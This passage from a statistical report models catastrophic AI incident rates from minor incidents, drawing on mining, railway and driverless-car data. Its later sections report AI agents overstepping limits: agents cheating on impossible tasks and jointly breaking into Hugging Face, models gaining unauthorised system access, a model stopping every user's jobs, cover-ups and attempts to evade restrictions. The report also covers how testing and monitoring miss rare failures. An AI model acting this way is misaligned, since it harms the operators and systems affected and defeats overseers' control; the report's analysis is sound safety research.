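Voluntary reports are also hard to get if regulators can use them to impose fines. Wei and Heim recommend considering separate systems, one for learning from incidents and one for holding companies responsible. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. The federal vehicle order provides data on lesser incidents in another way, by covering some crashes that only damage property as well as fatal ones.

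### Building an interval for the rate

The interval for the rate has to reflect uncertainty in the number of catastrophes, the slopes, the reporting probabilities and the exposure. The standard errors from ordinary regression cover only the slopes and intercepts, and after a penalised fit they are wrong even for those.

Ordinary standard errors assume that an estimate varies symmetrically around the true value. PRESTO's estimates are biased whenever the true slopes differ, and its estimates for neighbouring slopes are often exactly equal, so the difference between them stays at zero from one data set to the next. If the true multipliers at boundaries 2 and 3 were 4.2 and 15, a strong penalty would give both boundaries about 4.2. The standard error would be about 0.14 on the log-odds scale, but the slope at boundary 3 would be too low by 1.27, or nine standard errors. The bootstrap would not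 reveal this error either. Choosing the penalty from the same data adds uncertainty that the standard formula doesn't include.

A prior on how far the top slope may differ from the common one avoids this problem, because the interval then accounts for that possible difference. With the corrected data and the earlier prior standard deviation of 0.7, the multiplier at boundary 3 is 5.5, with an interval from 2.2 to 14, which gives an estimated catastrophe rate with write access of 0.52 per million tasks.

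The interval for that rate comes from repeating these steps a few thousand times:

1. Draw developers at random with replacement, taking all of each one's incidents and exposure together.
2. Draw the reporting probabilities and the error in the exposure from distributions that express how well they are known.
3. Weight the reports, refit the model and compute the rate. For a model with a prior, draw the slopes from the refitted distribution instead of using only the best estimate.

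The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole developers keeps related incidents together. If only a few systems account for most of the data, an analyst could draw systems instead. The list of developers to draw from must include those with no incidents, which have exposure but don't appear in an incident database.

A simpler calculation shows how much each source contributes. Mengesha and colleagues express uncertainty as a factor u, meaning that the true value lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u with 95% probability. For independent errors, the logarithms of the factors combine like standard deviations, as the square root of the sum of their squares. The table adds one source at a time:

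| Source of uncertainty | Factor | Interval so far, per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten catastrophes, if independent | 1.9 | 0.28 to 0.96 |
| Slope at boundary 3 | 1.6 | 0.24 to 1.1 |
| Reporting of moderate incidents with write access, 10% to 40% | 1.2 | 0.24 to 1.1 |
| Exposure | 1.5 | 0.21 to 1.3 |
| Ten catastrophes, if clustered by developer | 2.5 instead of 1.9 | 0.17 to 1.6 |

The exposure factor of 1.5 is the one Mengesha and colleagues chose for vehicle mileage. The last row shows a case in which four of the ten catastrophes came from one developer and the other six came from six different ones. This raises the relative error of the count from 32% to √(4² + 6 × 1²)/10, or 47%. The upper limit is now more than nine times the lower one, and clustering widens the interval more than the uncertain exposure did.

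Resampling has its own weakness when catastrophes are rare. For ten independent catastrophes, it gives a range of 4 to 17, slightly lower than the gamma limits of 4.8 and 18.4. If the data contain no catastrophes, every resample gives a rate of zero, so the analyst has to use the 3/N rule instead.

All these intervals are calculated as if the data included every catastrophe. If the data include only 80% of the catastrophes in each kind of deployment, the estimate and both its limits rise by a quarter.

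## Checking whether minor and severe incidents share risk factors

To check whether a risk factor has the same slope at every severity boundary, an analyst can plot the slopes, run Brant's test, compare models with and without equal slopes, and read the files on the worst incidents. With only ten catastrophes, all four checks are weak, so evidence from other fields matters too. Safety researchers have argued since the 1930s about whether minor and fatal accidents have the same causes, and driverless cars have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their crashes with human drivers' at several severities.

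### Plotting and testing the slopes

The plot shows the slope at each boundary with its 95% interval. For write access, the slopes are 1.33, 1.43 and 1.79. Their intervals overlap, but the one at boundary 3 is so wide that it would overlap with almost anything. Plotting the ratio between neighbouring multipliers is more useful. The multiplier at boundary 2 is 1.10 times the one at boundary 1, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.45. The multiplier at boundary 3 is 1.45 times the one at boundary 2, with an interval from 0.42 to 5.0.

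Brant's test, which the statistician Rollin Brant published in 1990, combines these differences into one number. It fits a separate logistic regression at each boundary and divides each difference between slopes by its standard error. The standard error has to allow for incidents that count at more than one boundary. In the running example the two differences are almost uncorrelated, so the test statistic is very nearly

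(0.096/0.139)² + (0.369/0.631)² = 0.82

If the slopes are equal, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each difference. A value of 0.82 or more would then occur 66% of the time, so the test does not reject equal slopes.

The third check is to fit the model once with a common slope and once with separate slopes, then double the difference in log-likelihood. This likelihood ratio statistic is 0.83, and its p-value is also 0.66. The two tests give different results when the catastrophes are split more unevenly between the groups. In the table below, the number of the ten catastrophes that involved write access varies, while each group still has 100 incidents at level 3 or higher.

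| Catastrophes with write access | Multiplier at boundary 3 | p-value, Brant's test | p-value, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 6.0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 8 of 10 | 16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 9 of 10 | 36 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | cannot be computed | below 0.001 |

Brant's test does not reject equal slopes even when nine of the ten catastrophes involve write access, because the standard error of the slope at the top severity boundary grows along with the slope. The likelihood ratio test is therefore better when few incidents fall above that boundary.

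With a large data set, Brant's test can reject the common slope because of differences too small to matter. If there were ten times as many incidents in the same proportions, Brant's statistic would be 8.2 and the p-value 0.02. More than half of that statistic would come from the difference between multipliers of 3.8 and 4.2 at the lower boundaries, which would hardly change a forecast. An analyst should check the size of the differences before abandoning the common slope.

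For the last check, two people read the files on all ten catastrophes and on a random sample of lesser incidents, and list the causes of each. They look for causes that appear in several catastrophes but in hardly any minor incidents, such as a failed backup. This can reveal a risk factor that nobody thought to include in the model. But a cause behind a quarter of all catastrophes would still have a 6% chance of appearing in none of the ten files. Investigators also tend to examine severe incidents more thoroughly, so some causes may seem absent from minor incidents only because nobody looked for them.

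### What a passed test is worth

The top slope has a standard error of about 0.65. For a two-sided 5% test to have 80% power, the true slope must differ from the common one by

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.65 = 1.8

which is about a sixfold difference in the multiplier. If the multiplier is 3.8 at the lower boundaries, the test will reliably detect a departure only if the true multiplier at boundary 3 is above 23 or below 0.6.

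Even this is optimistic, because a higher multiplier concentrates the catastrophes in one group and increases the standard error. With the common multiplier of 3.8, we would expect 49% of catastrophes to involve write access. An exact 5% test on ten catastrophes rejects that share only if at least nine or at most one involve write access. The chance of seeing nine or more reaches 80% only when the multiplier is about 44, nearly twelve times the common one.

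Suppose an analyst thinks multipliers of 3.8 and 15 at boundary 3 are equally likely. The data would pass the exact test 98% of the time if the multiplier were 3.8 and 66% of the time if it were 15. A pass raises the probability of 3.8, the common multiplier, only from 50% to 60%. Using the actual split of six and four instead raises it to 66%.

The tests work much better lower on the scale, where they can detect a 1.5-fold difference between boundaries 1 and 2 with 80% power. A pass there is good evidence that the same slope applies to moderate and severe incidents, but applying it to catastrophes is still extrapolation. Detecting a doubled multiplier at boundary 3 would take about 65 catastrophes, or thirteen years of data at five a year. Until then, an analyst should report the interval from 0.42 to 5.0 and not only that the model passed.

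### Heinrich's accident triangle

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury, and drew the three numbers as a triangle. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, report that he analysed about 50,000 incidents. His original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio.

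Heinrich's triangle combines the claim that the ratio of minor to major accidents is stable with the claim that accidents of all severities have the same causes. Safety researchers call the second claim the common cause hypothesis. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) reports that Heinrich offered little evidence for this hypothesis, and that the 1980 edition of his book rejected it for confusing what makes accidents frequent with what makes them severe.

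The ratio of minor to severe incidents can be stable even if they have different causes. Suppose every factory in an industry has 300 accidents without injury, 29 minor injuries and one major injury a year. Wet floors cause 200 of the accidents without injury and 20 of the minor injuries, and a badly maintained crane causes the major injury. The ratio is the same at every factory, but drying the floors would change it from 300:29:1 to 100:9:1 without preventing any major injuries.

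National statistics can therefore support the first claim but not the second. Jörgensen (2015) notes that European accident statistics are roughly pyramid-shaped, but treats as open whether minor accidents can teach us to prevent serious ones.

A stable ratio matters for the ordinal model because equal slopes imply a stable ratio when the data have one row for every use of a system, as derived earlier.

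### Deaths in US mines

Yorio and Moore tested whether a mine's less serious incidents predict deaths there in the following year. They used mandatory reports from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012. At least one person died in 668 of the mine-years in that period. They first fitted four logistic regressions, one for each type of incident, and then a fifth that included all four types and the logarithm of hours worked.

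| One more incident in the previous year | Incidents in the data | Multiplier for the odds of a death | Multiplier after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

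The multiplier for a disabling injury falls from 6.63 to 1.37 in the adjusted model, and this seems to be mainly because large mines have more incidents of every kind. In the same model, doubling the hours worked multiplies the odds of a death by about 1.7. Anyone who predicts severe AI incidents from a developer's count of minor ones without adjusting for exposure would probably also overstate how strongly the minor ones predict the severe ones.

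In the table, events without injury are less common than minor injuries, which are less common than injuries with lost days, so the counts don't form a triangle. This is at least partly because mines only have to report certain kinds of events without injury, such as roof falls and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes.

Yorio and Moore found a triangle-like pattern in the risk of death when they grouped mines by total days lost instead. Compared with mines that lost no days, the adjusted odds of a death the next year were 0.95 times as high after 1–16 lost days, 1.75 times after 17–100, and 2.69 times after more than 100. But they chose these groups by looking for the points where the effect changed, so the same data cannot independently confirm the pattern.

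This is reasonable evidence that some lesser incidents help predict deaths even after adjusting for hours worked. It doesn't show whether those incidents and deaths share causes, because the models use the number of incidents at each mine, not their causes. A poorly managed mine could have many twisted ankles because of loose rock and occasional deaths because of bad ventilation. Yorio and Moore leave that question to future research.

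About three-quarters of the events without injury were falls from a mine's roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. These near misses may predict deaths because they involve the same hazard. But the model does not adjust for the type of mine, so the near misses may just be more common in mines that are more dangerous for other reasons.

### Comparing the causes of minor and severe accidents

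Studies that directly examine causes disagree about whether minor and severe incidents share them. Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities*, analysed injury data from six large companies and concluded that serious and fatal injuries often have different causes from lesser ones. About 80% of the lesser injuries had little potential to be serious. In US national data, the rate of recordable injuries had fallen steadily for ten years while the fatality rate stayed roughly level, which contradicts the idea that preventing minor injuries prevents deaths in proportion. Krause accepts the accident triangle as a description but not as a way to predict serious injuries.

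This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a consultancy study that seven companies sponsored, and Krause does not give the number of injuries behind the 80%. A fall in recordable injuries could also partly reflect less reporting of minor ones. If the finding is right, an analyst could keep only the minor incidents that might have become serious. If a fifth of the 8,000 minor incidents in the invented data qualified, the analyst would still have 1,600.

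Yorio and Moore also cite a 1998 paper by Saloniemi and Oksanen as evidence that causes differ by severity, and a 2004 study of UK railways by Wright and van der Schaaf as evidence that they are consistent. In an earlier doctoral thesis, Wright assigned 750 causes, chosen from a list of 21, to 240 incidents at one UK railway company, then compared how often each cause appeared in near misses, in incidents with damage, and in incidents with injuries or deaths. Only knowledge-based errors, training and procedures differed significantly, which Wright calls "qualified support" for common causes. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses involving trains that passed stop signals on Dutch railways.

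The 18 causes without a significant difference are weak evidence that minor and severe incidents share causes, because the test could have missed real differences, as Brant's test can. If the 240 incidents were evenly divided between the three severities, a cause present in 20% of one group would have to be present in about 40% of another for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The incidents also came from both management reports and a voluntary reporting system, so differences in how thoroughly people investigated them could create or hide differences in causes.

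A more basic problem is that these studies test a stricter condition than the ordinal model requires. If a cause is equally common at every severity level, it has no effect on how severe an incident becomes, and its slopes in a model fitted only to incidents are all zero. Proportional odds only requires the slopes to be equal. In the invented data, write access is present in 15% of minor incidents, 39% of moderate ones, 49% of severe ones and 60% of catastrophic ones. By Wright's method, this pattern would count as evidence against common causes, although the data are consistent with a common slope.

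Krause's finding that causes differ between minor and severe incidents therefore doesn't refute proportional odds. Wright's finding that most causes are similar supports the assumption only if the slopes are zero. To test it, researchers would have to estimate how much each cause changes the odds of passing each severity boundary.

### Driverless cars at several severities

Driverless cars allow a more direct test on an AI system. The risk factor is driverless operation, and exposure is miles driven. Since crashes are rare per mile, the all-use version of proportional odds implies that the ratio of the driverless crash rate to the rate for human drivers is the same at every severity.

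Waymo's own data set is the largest and runs through June 2026. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles. It found that Waymo had 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

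In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving automated vehicles and kept those that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. Jang's paper on insurance pricing also cites a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. The table gives Waymo's rate as a fraction of the human rate.

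| Source | Less severe outcome | More severe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | No injury: 0.37 | Non-fatal injury: 0.19 |
| Liability claims cited by Jang | Property damage: 0.12 | Bodily injury: 0.08 |
| *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* | Any injury: 0.21 | Suspected serious injury: 0.15 |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Any injury: 0.18 | Serious injury or death: 0.05 |

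The ratio is lower for the more severe outcome in every row, but some of these differences are weak evidence. The insurance figures come from only nine property claims and two injury claims. In Teoh and colleagues' data, the difference between 0.37 and 0.19 is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but injury severity was unknown for seven of the 64 crashes. If crashes of unknown severity are counted as injury crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, the 0.19 rises to 0.25 and the difference is no longer significant. They found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

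Waymo's own data provide the strongest evidence against equal ratios. Its cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, a ratio of 0.18, and three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the ratio of 0.18 also applied to serious crashes, we would expect about ten, and the chance of three or fewer would be below 1%.

The gap has also widened with more miles driven. The reduction in serious crashes was 92% in Waymo's update at about 170 million miles, 94% at 220 million in a later post by Waymo (2026), and 95% in June. The reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82%. But each update includes the earlier crashes, so the updates are not independent evidence.

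An analyst who applied the ratio for crashes without injury (0.37) to serious crashes would have predicted 21 of them instead of three. That error is on the cautious side, but the method could underestimate the risk for other AI systems.

The weaker, incident-only version of proportional odds also looks doubtful. In Teoh and colleagues' data, driverless operation multiplies the odds that a crash causes injury by 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how we treat crashes of unknown severity. Dividing Waymo's ratio for serious crashes by Teoh and colleagues' ratio for all crashes, 0.05/0.32, gives a multiplier of about 0.16 for serious injury. The interval is wide, from about 0.03 to 0.47, because there were only three serious crashes.

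### Differences in crash definitions and occupancy

Differences in what counts as a crash can also make the ratios unequal. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) reports that Cruise's driverless cars had 44 crashes in about 727,000 miles in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023, nearly four times the rate per mile of human Uber drivers in 2020. Only two of the 44 caused injuries, so Cruise's injury rate was about a quarter lower than Uber's. Part of this reversal probably comes from reporting, because Cruise had to report every crash, however slight, and Uber drivers may not have reported all of theirs.

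Waymo's comparison partly corrects for this. It raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to the police, but makes no correction for serious crashes. Without the correction, the ratio for any injury would be 0.26 instead of 0.18, even further from the 0.05 for serious crashes. Correcting the human rate of serious crashes too would lower the 0.05, which would also widen the gap.

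Other differences in definition could narrow the gap between the two ratios. Waymo counts a crash as causing injury if anyone alleges an injury, but counts it as serious only if a police report confirms that it was. If Waymo cannot get the police report in time, it marks the severity as unknown. About seven missing serious crashes would make the two ratios equal.

Towing is an especially poor measure of severity for driverless cars because operators send a tow truck whenever a car can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Counting every tow as severe made backing crashes look ten times as common among severe driverless crashes as among human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe backing crashes remained.

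Many driverless cars also travel empty, so there is nobody inside to hurt. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no occupants, and only 19% of the crashes involving these empty cars caused a known or possible injury. The figure was 45% for occupied Waymo cars, close to the 42% for human drivers. Empty cars could explain most of the difference between the ratios for crashes with and without injury, though these numbers are small.

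Occupancy explains less of the difference in Jang's larger sample. Injuries occurred in 28% of all driverless crashes, 44% of driverless crashes with occupants and 66% of crashes with human drivers, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap. Occupied cars may also drive on different routes and at different times from empty ones. Either way, an empty seat can prevent an injury but not a collision, so its effect depends on the severity boundary.

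### Differences in crash types

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies greatly by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404, a ratio of 0.04. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169, a ratio of 0.52. In most of the rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, another driver hit the automated vehicle.

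Within each of these types, the ratio changes little between two measures of severity. For crashes in which an airbag deployed, it is 0.05 at intersections and 0.60 for rear-end collisions. The overall ratio is 0.18 for both airbag and injury crashes.

A change in the mix of crash types could therefore explain why serious crashes have a lower ratio. Taking only these two types, the overall injury ratio is (15 + 88)/(404 + 169) = 0.18. Suppose that rear-end collisions make up 29% of human drivers' injury crashes of these two types but only 5% of the serious ones. Even if the ratio within each type were the same at every severity, the ratio for serious crashes would be

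0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.06

which is close to the 0.05 that Waymo observed. The 5% is invented, and three serious crashes are too few to test the explanation by type. But it would mean that minor crashes can predict severe ones of the same type, even though the pooled ratio fails.

An operator can't use crash type as an ordinary risk factor, because nobody knows it before the crash. An analyst could instead fit a separate model for each type and add up the predicted rates of severe crashes, as with different types of harm. But that would leave even fewer severe crashes for checking each model's slopes.

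## Where shared risk factors fail in AI deployments

An analyst who assumed a common slope for Waymo's cars would have overestimated their rate of severe crashes. For other AI systems, the same assumption can make the estimate too low, because some features that reduce minor incidents have no effect on catastrophes or even make them more likely.

Suppose that, in the invented data, write access makes moderate and severe incidents more likely but has no effect at boundary 3, so every incident has a 0.1% chance of being catastrophic. The proportional odds model would still estimate 0.24% with write access, which is 2.4 times the true value, and 0.064% without it, which is 36% too low. This is because its slope comes almost entirely from boundary 1. The case is unlikely, since six of the ten catastrophes in the data involved write access, and six or more would do so less than 1% of the time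 if it had no effect at boundary 3. But the model's estimates would be much the same if only two of the ten had involved it.

### More capable models

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but people give it harder tasks, and its mistakes can do more damage. Anthropic described this pattern in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks. When working as an agent, the model took reckless or destructive actions at a "uniquely low rate", but those actions tended to have more dramatic consequences than the mistakes of less capable models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls the model its best-aligned to date, yet rates the overall risk as higher than for earlier models, though still very low.

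These are a developer's qualitative judgements. Anthropic mentions a few dozen significant incidents in internal use but doesn't break them down by severity, so outsiders can't estimate slopes from them.

Suppose a stronger AI model halves the odds per task of passing each boundary up to boundary 2, but triples the odds of a catastrophe. In the all-use version of the proportional odds model, where every task is a row of data, the common slope comes from the many minor incidents. The estimated multiplier for the odds of a catastrophe is therefore 0.5 instead of 3, which is too low by a factor of six.

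Suppose also that the stronger model handled a fifth of tasks during the period when the ten catastrophes occurred, and an operator now moves every task to it. Under the common slope, the average multiplier for the old mix is 0.9 (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), so the operator would expect 10 × 0.5/0.9, or about 6 catastrophes, over the next period of the same length. The true average was 1.4 (0.8 + 0.2 × 3), so the correct expectation is 10 × 3/1.4, or about 21.

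A fused penalty might not reveal the problem. On average, 4.3 of the ten catastrophes would involve the stronger model, whereas a common slope predicts 1.1. If nλ were above the difference of 3.2, the penalty would make the top slope equal to the one below it.

The incident-only version can avoid the error if damage rises at every step and not just at the last one. Suppose the stronger model has half as many incidents per task, but each incident has six times the odds of passing any given boundary. If the old model's incidents have the severity shares seen without write access, the rates change as follows:

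| Outcome | Rate per task, relative to the old model |
|---|---|
| Any incident | 0.5 |
| Moderate or worse | 1.7 |
| Severe or worse | 2.8 |
| Catastrophic | 3.0 |

The catastrophe rate again triples, but now a common slope is exactly right in the incident-only version, and the moderate incidents are enough to estimate it. If a new model has fewer minor incidents but more moderate ones, its catastrophe rate has probably risen too.

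Either version needs a measure of capability, such as a benchmark score, as a risk factor, but capability seldom changes alone. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, Anthropic often gave the model more permissions and less human supervision than earlier models because it was more reliable. If a regression omits permissions, its slope for capability will include their effect. Including both makes each slope less precise, because correlation between two risk factors multiplies the variance of their slopes by about 1/(1 − r²). With a correlation r of 0.9, the analyst needs about five times as many incidents for the same precision.

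### Misuse and accidents

The loss from an accident depends on how far an error spreads before someone stops it, whereas a person committing fraud tries to make the loss as large as possible. A precaution that works well against accidents may do little against fraud.

Suppose human review halves the odds that an accident passes any boundary but has no effect on misuse. Suppose also that, without review, misuse accounts for 30% of incidents that pass boundary 1 and 80% of catastrophes. If we treat odds as probabilities, the multiplier for human review in the pooled data is about 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65 at boundary 1 and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9 at boundary 3. An operator who relied on the first figure would expect review to prevent 35% of catastrophes, but it would prevent only 10%.

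PRESTO has almost no chance of detecting this. If half of all incidents had human review, the two multipliers would imply 3.9 and 4.7 reviewed cases among ten catastrophes, a difference of less than one case.

The pooled slope would also drift over time. MIT finds that the proportion of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the proportion due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. MIT advises treating these trends as indicative, because they partly reflect what people choose to report and because a language model assigned the causes. Still, if misuse is becoming more common, a slope for human review estimated on older data will overstate how useful review now is.

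The obvious remedy is to analyse misuse and accidents separately. *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* provides a precedent from vehicle crash research. Its likelihood ratio tests supported separate models for driver assistance and automated driving, with 13 significant variables in the first and 17 in the second. Some of the difference may come from reporting, because the two kinds of vehicle have different crash-reporting criteria.

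Fitting separate models for misuse and system failures would make the estimates less precise. In the MIT export that Giudici and colleagues analysed, the misuse model would have 567 incidents and the failures model 314. If severity and risk factors were similarly distributed in each group, the standard errors of the slopes would be 1.6 times as large for misuse and 2.2 times as large for failures as for the full data. Of the ten incidents with the highest rating for direct financial harm, about four would go to misuse and two to failures if they were split in proportion to group size. But most may well be frauds, which would leave the failures model with none.

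A simpler option is to keep one statistical model and let only some slopes depend on intent, which adds one slope for each of those risk factors. The extra slope is clearly worthwhile for human review, but the AI model's age might reasonably have the same slope for intentional and unintentional incidents.

### Safeguards that stop only mild failures

A spending alert may catch an agent that buys the wrong item but miss one that misreports its purchases. To show how a partial safeguard affects the estimates, the table compares two filters that never stop a catastrophic incident. In each case, one of two equal groups of deployments installs the filter. Without it, each group would have 4,000 minor, 900 moderate, 95 severe and 5 catastrophic incidents.

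| The filter stops | True change in catastrophes | Common slope, all-use version | Common slope, incident-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of minor incidents | None | 64% fewer | 73% more |
| 80% of minor, moderate and severe incidents | None | 80% fewer | 79% fewer |

In the first row, incidents fall from 5,000 to 1,800, and the all-use version wrongly applies that drop to catastrophes. The incident-only version wrongly predicts a rise in catastrophes. With most minor incidents gone, the remaining ones are more severe on average, and the fitted severity multiplier of 4.8 more than offsets the lower incident rate.

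PRESTO handles the first filter well. In the incident-only version, the separate multipliers are 5.0 at boundary 1 and 2.9 and 2.8 at the next two. Hundreds of incidents support the difference between the first two multipliers, so removing it would take an nλ of about 20. When the top two slopes are equal and the first is free, the estimated effect on catastrophes is close to the true effect, which is none.

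The second filter is more dangerous because its multipliers are 1.0, 1.2 and 5.0. It doesn't stop catastrophes, but only data on catastrophes would show this, and an nλ of about 3 is enough to hide the difference. An operator would then conclude that the filter prevents four out of five catastrophes.

Testing before release can have the same blind spot. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before letting staff use it as an agent. The tests found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the testers recommended going ahead. Anthropic later concluded that the short window had encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures, and that they had not tested long tasks enough. The most concerning behaviours appeared only during monitored use.

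Some failures escape testing partly because they are rare. By the 3/N rule, testers need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000, and three million for one that occurs once in a million. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by earlier versions of the model in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. A short test would almost certainly miss behaviour that rare, even if it caught most of the common failures.

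Anyone who adds a safeguard to the statistical model as a risk factor should therefore record which failures it was designed to stop, because a factor like "passed pre-release testing" is too broad to have the same slope at every severity level.

### Permissions and limits

Permissions often don't affect whether an error occurs, but they determine how much damage it can do. The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* describes a researcher who asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation job. The model stopped all similar jobs for every user, despite warnings to be careful. If it had been permitted to stop only that researcher's jobs, the same mistake would have inconvenienced only that researcher.

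The extreme case is a hard limit on the losses a deployment can cause. Suppose that catastrophic incidents are losses above $100 million, as in an earlier example, and that half of the 10,000 incidents come from deployments that cannot move that much money. All ten catastrophes then come from the deployments without the limit. If the limit doesn't affect smaller losses, the common slope is zero and the model assigns five catastrophes to each group, which understates the risk from deployments without the limit by half.

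Here the catastrophes provide good evidence, because all ten would fall in the same half by chance only 0.2% of the time. But PRESTO would still assign two catastrophes to deployments where none is possible at an nλ of 2, and five at an nλ of 5 or more.

Leaving this slope unfused is better. The unpenalised estimate is minus infinity, which gives a probability of zero, and that is correct if the limit holds. Anthropic's monitoring of early versions of Mythos Preview found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, and these attempts were often ineffective. But a very capable agent might still exceed its limit, and an analyst could allow for this with a small minimum probability, chosen by judgement.

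For ordinary permissions, a free slope at the top adds more error because it has to be estimated from the catastrophes alone. With ten catastrophes, the earlier formula gives a typical relative error in the estimated probabilities of 32% with no free slopes, 45% with one, 55% with two and 63% with three. An analyst can therefore reasonably free perhaps one slope, and should choose it before looking at the results.

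Another remedy is to keep only incidents that could have become catastrophic. If the data include permissions, analysts can easily do this by dropping every deployment whose limits rule out a catastrophe, including its moderate and severe incidents. If a fifth of the lesser incidents remained in each group, the standard error of the slope for write access at boundary 1 would rise from 0.055 to 0.12. This loss of precision is worth accepting because the slope would then describe only deployments where a catastrophe is possible.

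However, public reports seldom include such data, although Sidhu and colleagues list changes in an agent's permissions among the technical details that monitoring should preserve. Without the data, reviewers would have to judge each minor report, and a small bias in their judgement could do more harm than the lost data. For example, reviewers might keep 30% of minor incidents with write access but only 18% of the others, because disaster is easier to imagine where an agent could change things. The multiplier at boundary 1 would then fall from 3.8 to 2.3. Rating every incident's potential severity, as Tewari and Paiva propose, requires the same kind of judgement and reading all 8,000 minor reports.

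### Many copies of one system

A thousand copies of one AI system might all make the same mistake at the same moment, which even two human drivers seldom do. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1% chance per day of a minor failure. About ten will fail each day, and if the failures are independent, 400 will practically never happen on the same day. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each day that a faulty update disables half the copies at once. Over 1,000 days, the operator can expect about 10,000 minor incidents and one mass failure.

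Suppose the operator splits the work equally between two unrelated models, each with the same risks. The number of minor failures stays the same. A catastrophe, defined as the failure of 400 or more copies, now requires both models to receive a faulty update on the same day, so its daily probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The multiplier for using two models is 1 at the lower boundaries and 0.001 at the top. No penalty setting could reveal this difference, because nearly three years of data would contain about one mass failure.

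Copies can also influence each other. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff worked at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

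OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on one cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, which gave them a common reason to look for ways to cheat. One agent coordinated much of the work. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received assignments that originated with it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that one internal model was the main one involved and another accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

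In a data set with one row per incident, the break-in gets one row. Entering it as 700 rows would imply a relative error of 1/√700, or 4%, for something that happened once. The fused penalty would not protect against this, because the data count for more against the penalty as the number of rows grows. A surplus of a few incidents normally decides whether the top slope can differ, and hundreds of rows from the same test would easily exceed that.

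The individual agents are weak evidence even about their own behaviour. Taken as independent, 700 participants out of 1,200 would mean that an agent in this position joins an attack 58% of the time, give or take 3 percentage points. But if the decisions of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the 1,200 are worth only

1,200 / (1 + 1,199ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05 that is about 20 agents, and the margin grows to 22 points. With a correlation of 0.3 it is about three agents, which is too few to estimate anything. The real correlation was probably high, because METR found that by the afternoon of 11 July the vast majority of agents then using the message board were taking part.

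A shared cause can connect incidents even when the agents never communicate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation. The count has gamma limits of 1.1 and 10.2 if we treat the incidents as four independent events, but 0.1 and 22 if we treat them as a single event that produced all four.

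The choice of exposure matters even more here. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no case as severe beyond the four, so the rate was one in 120 million. Its first search had found three of the four among about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. The second rate is more relevant to anyone running similar tests, but it applies only where the same mistake is possible.

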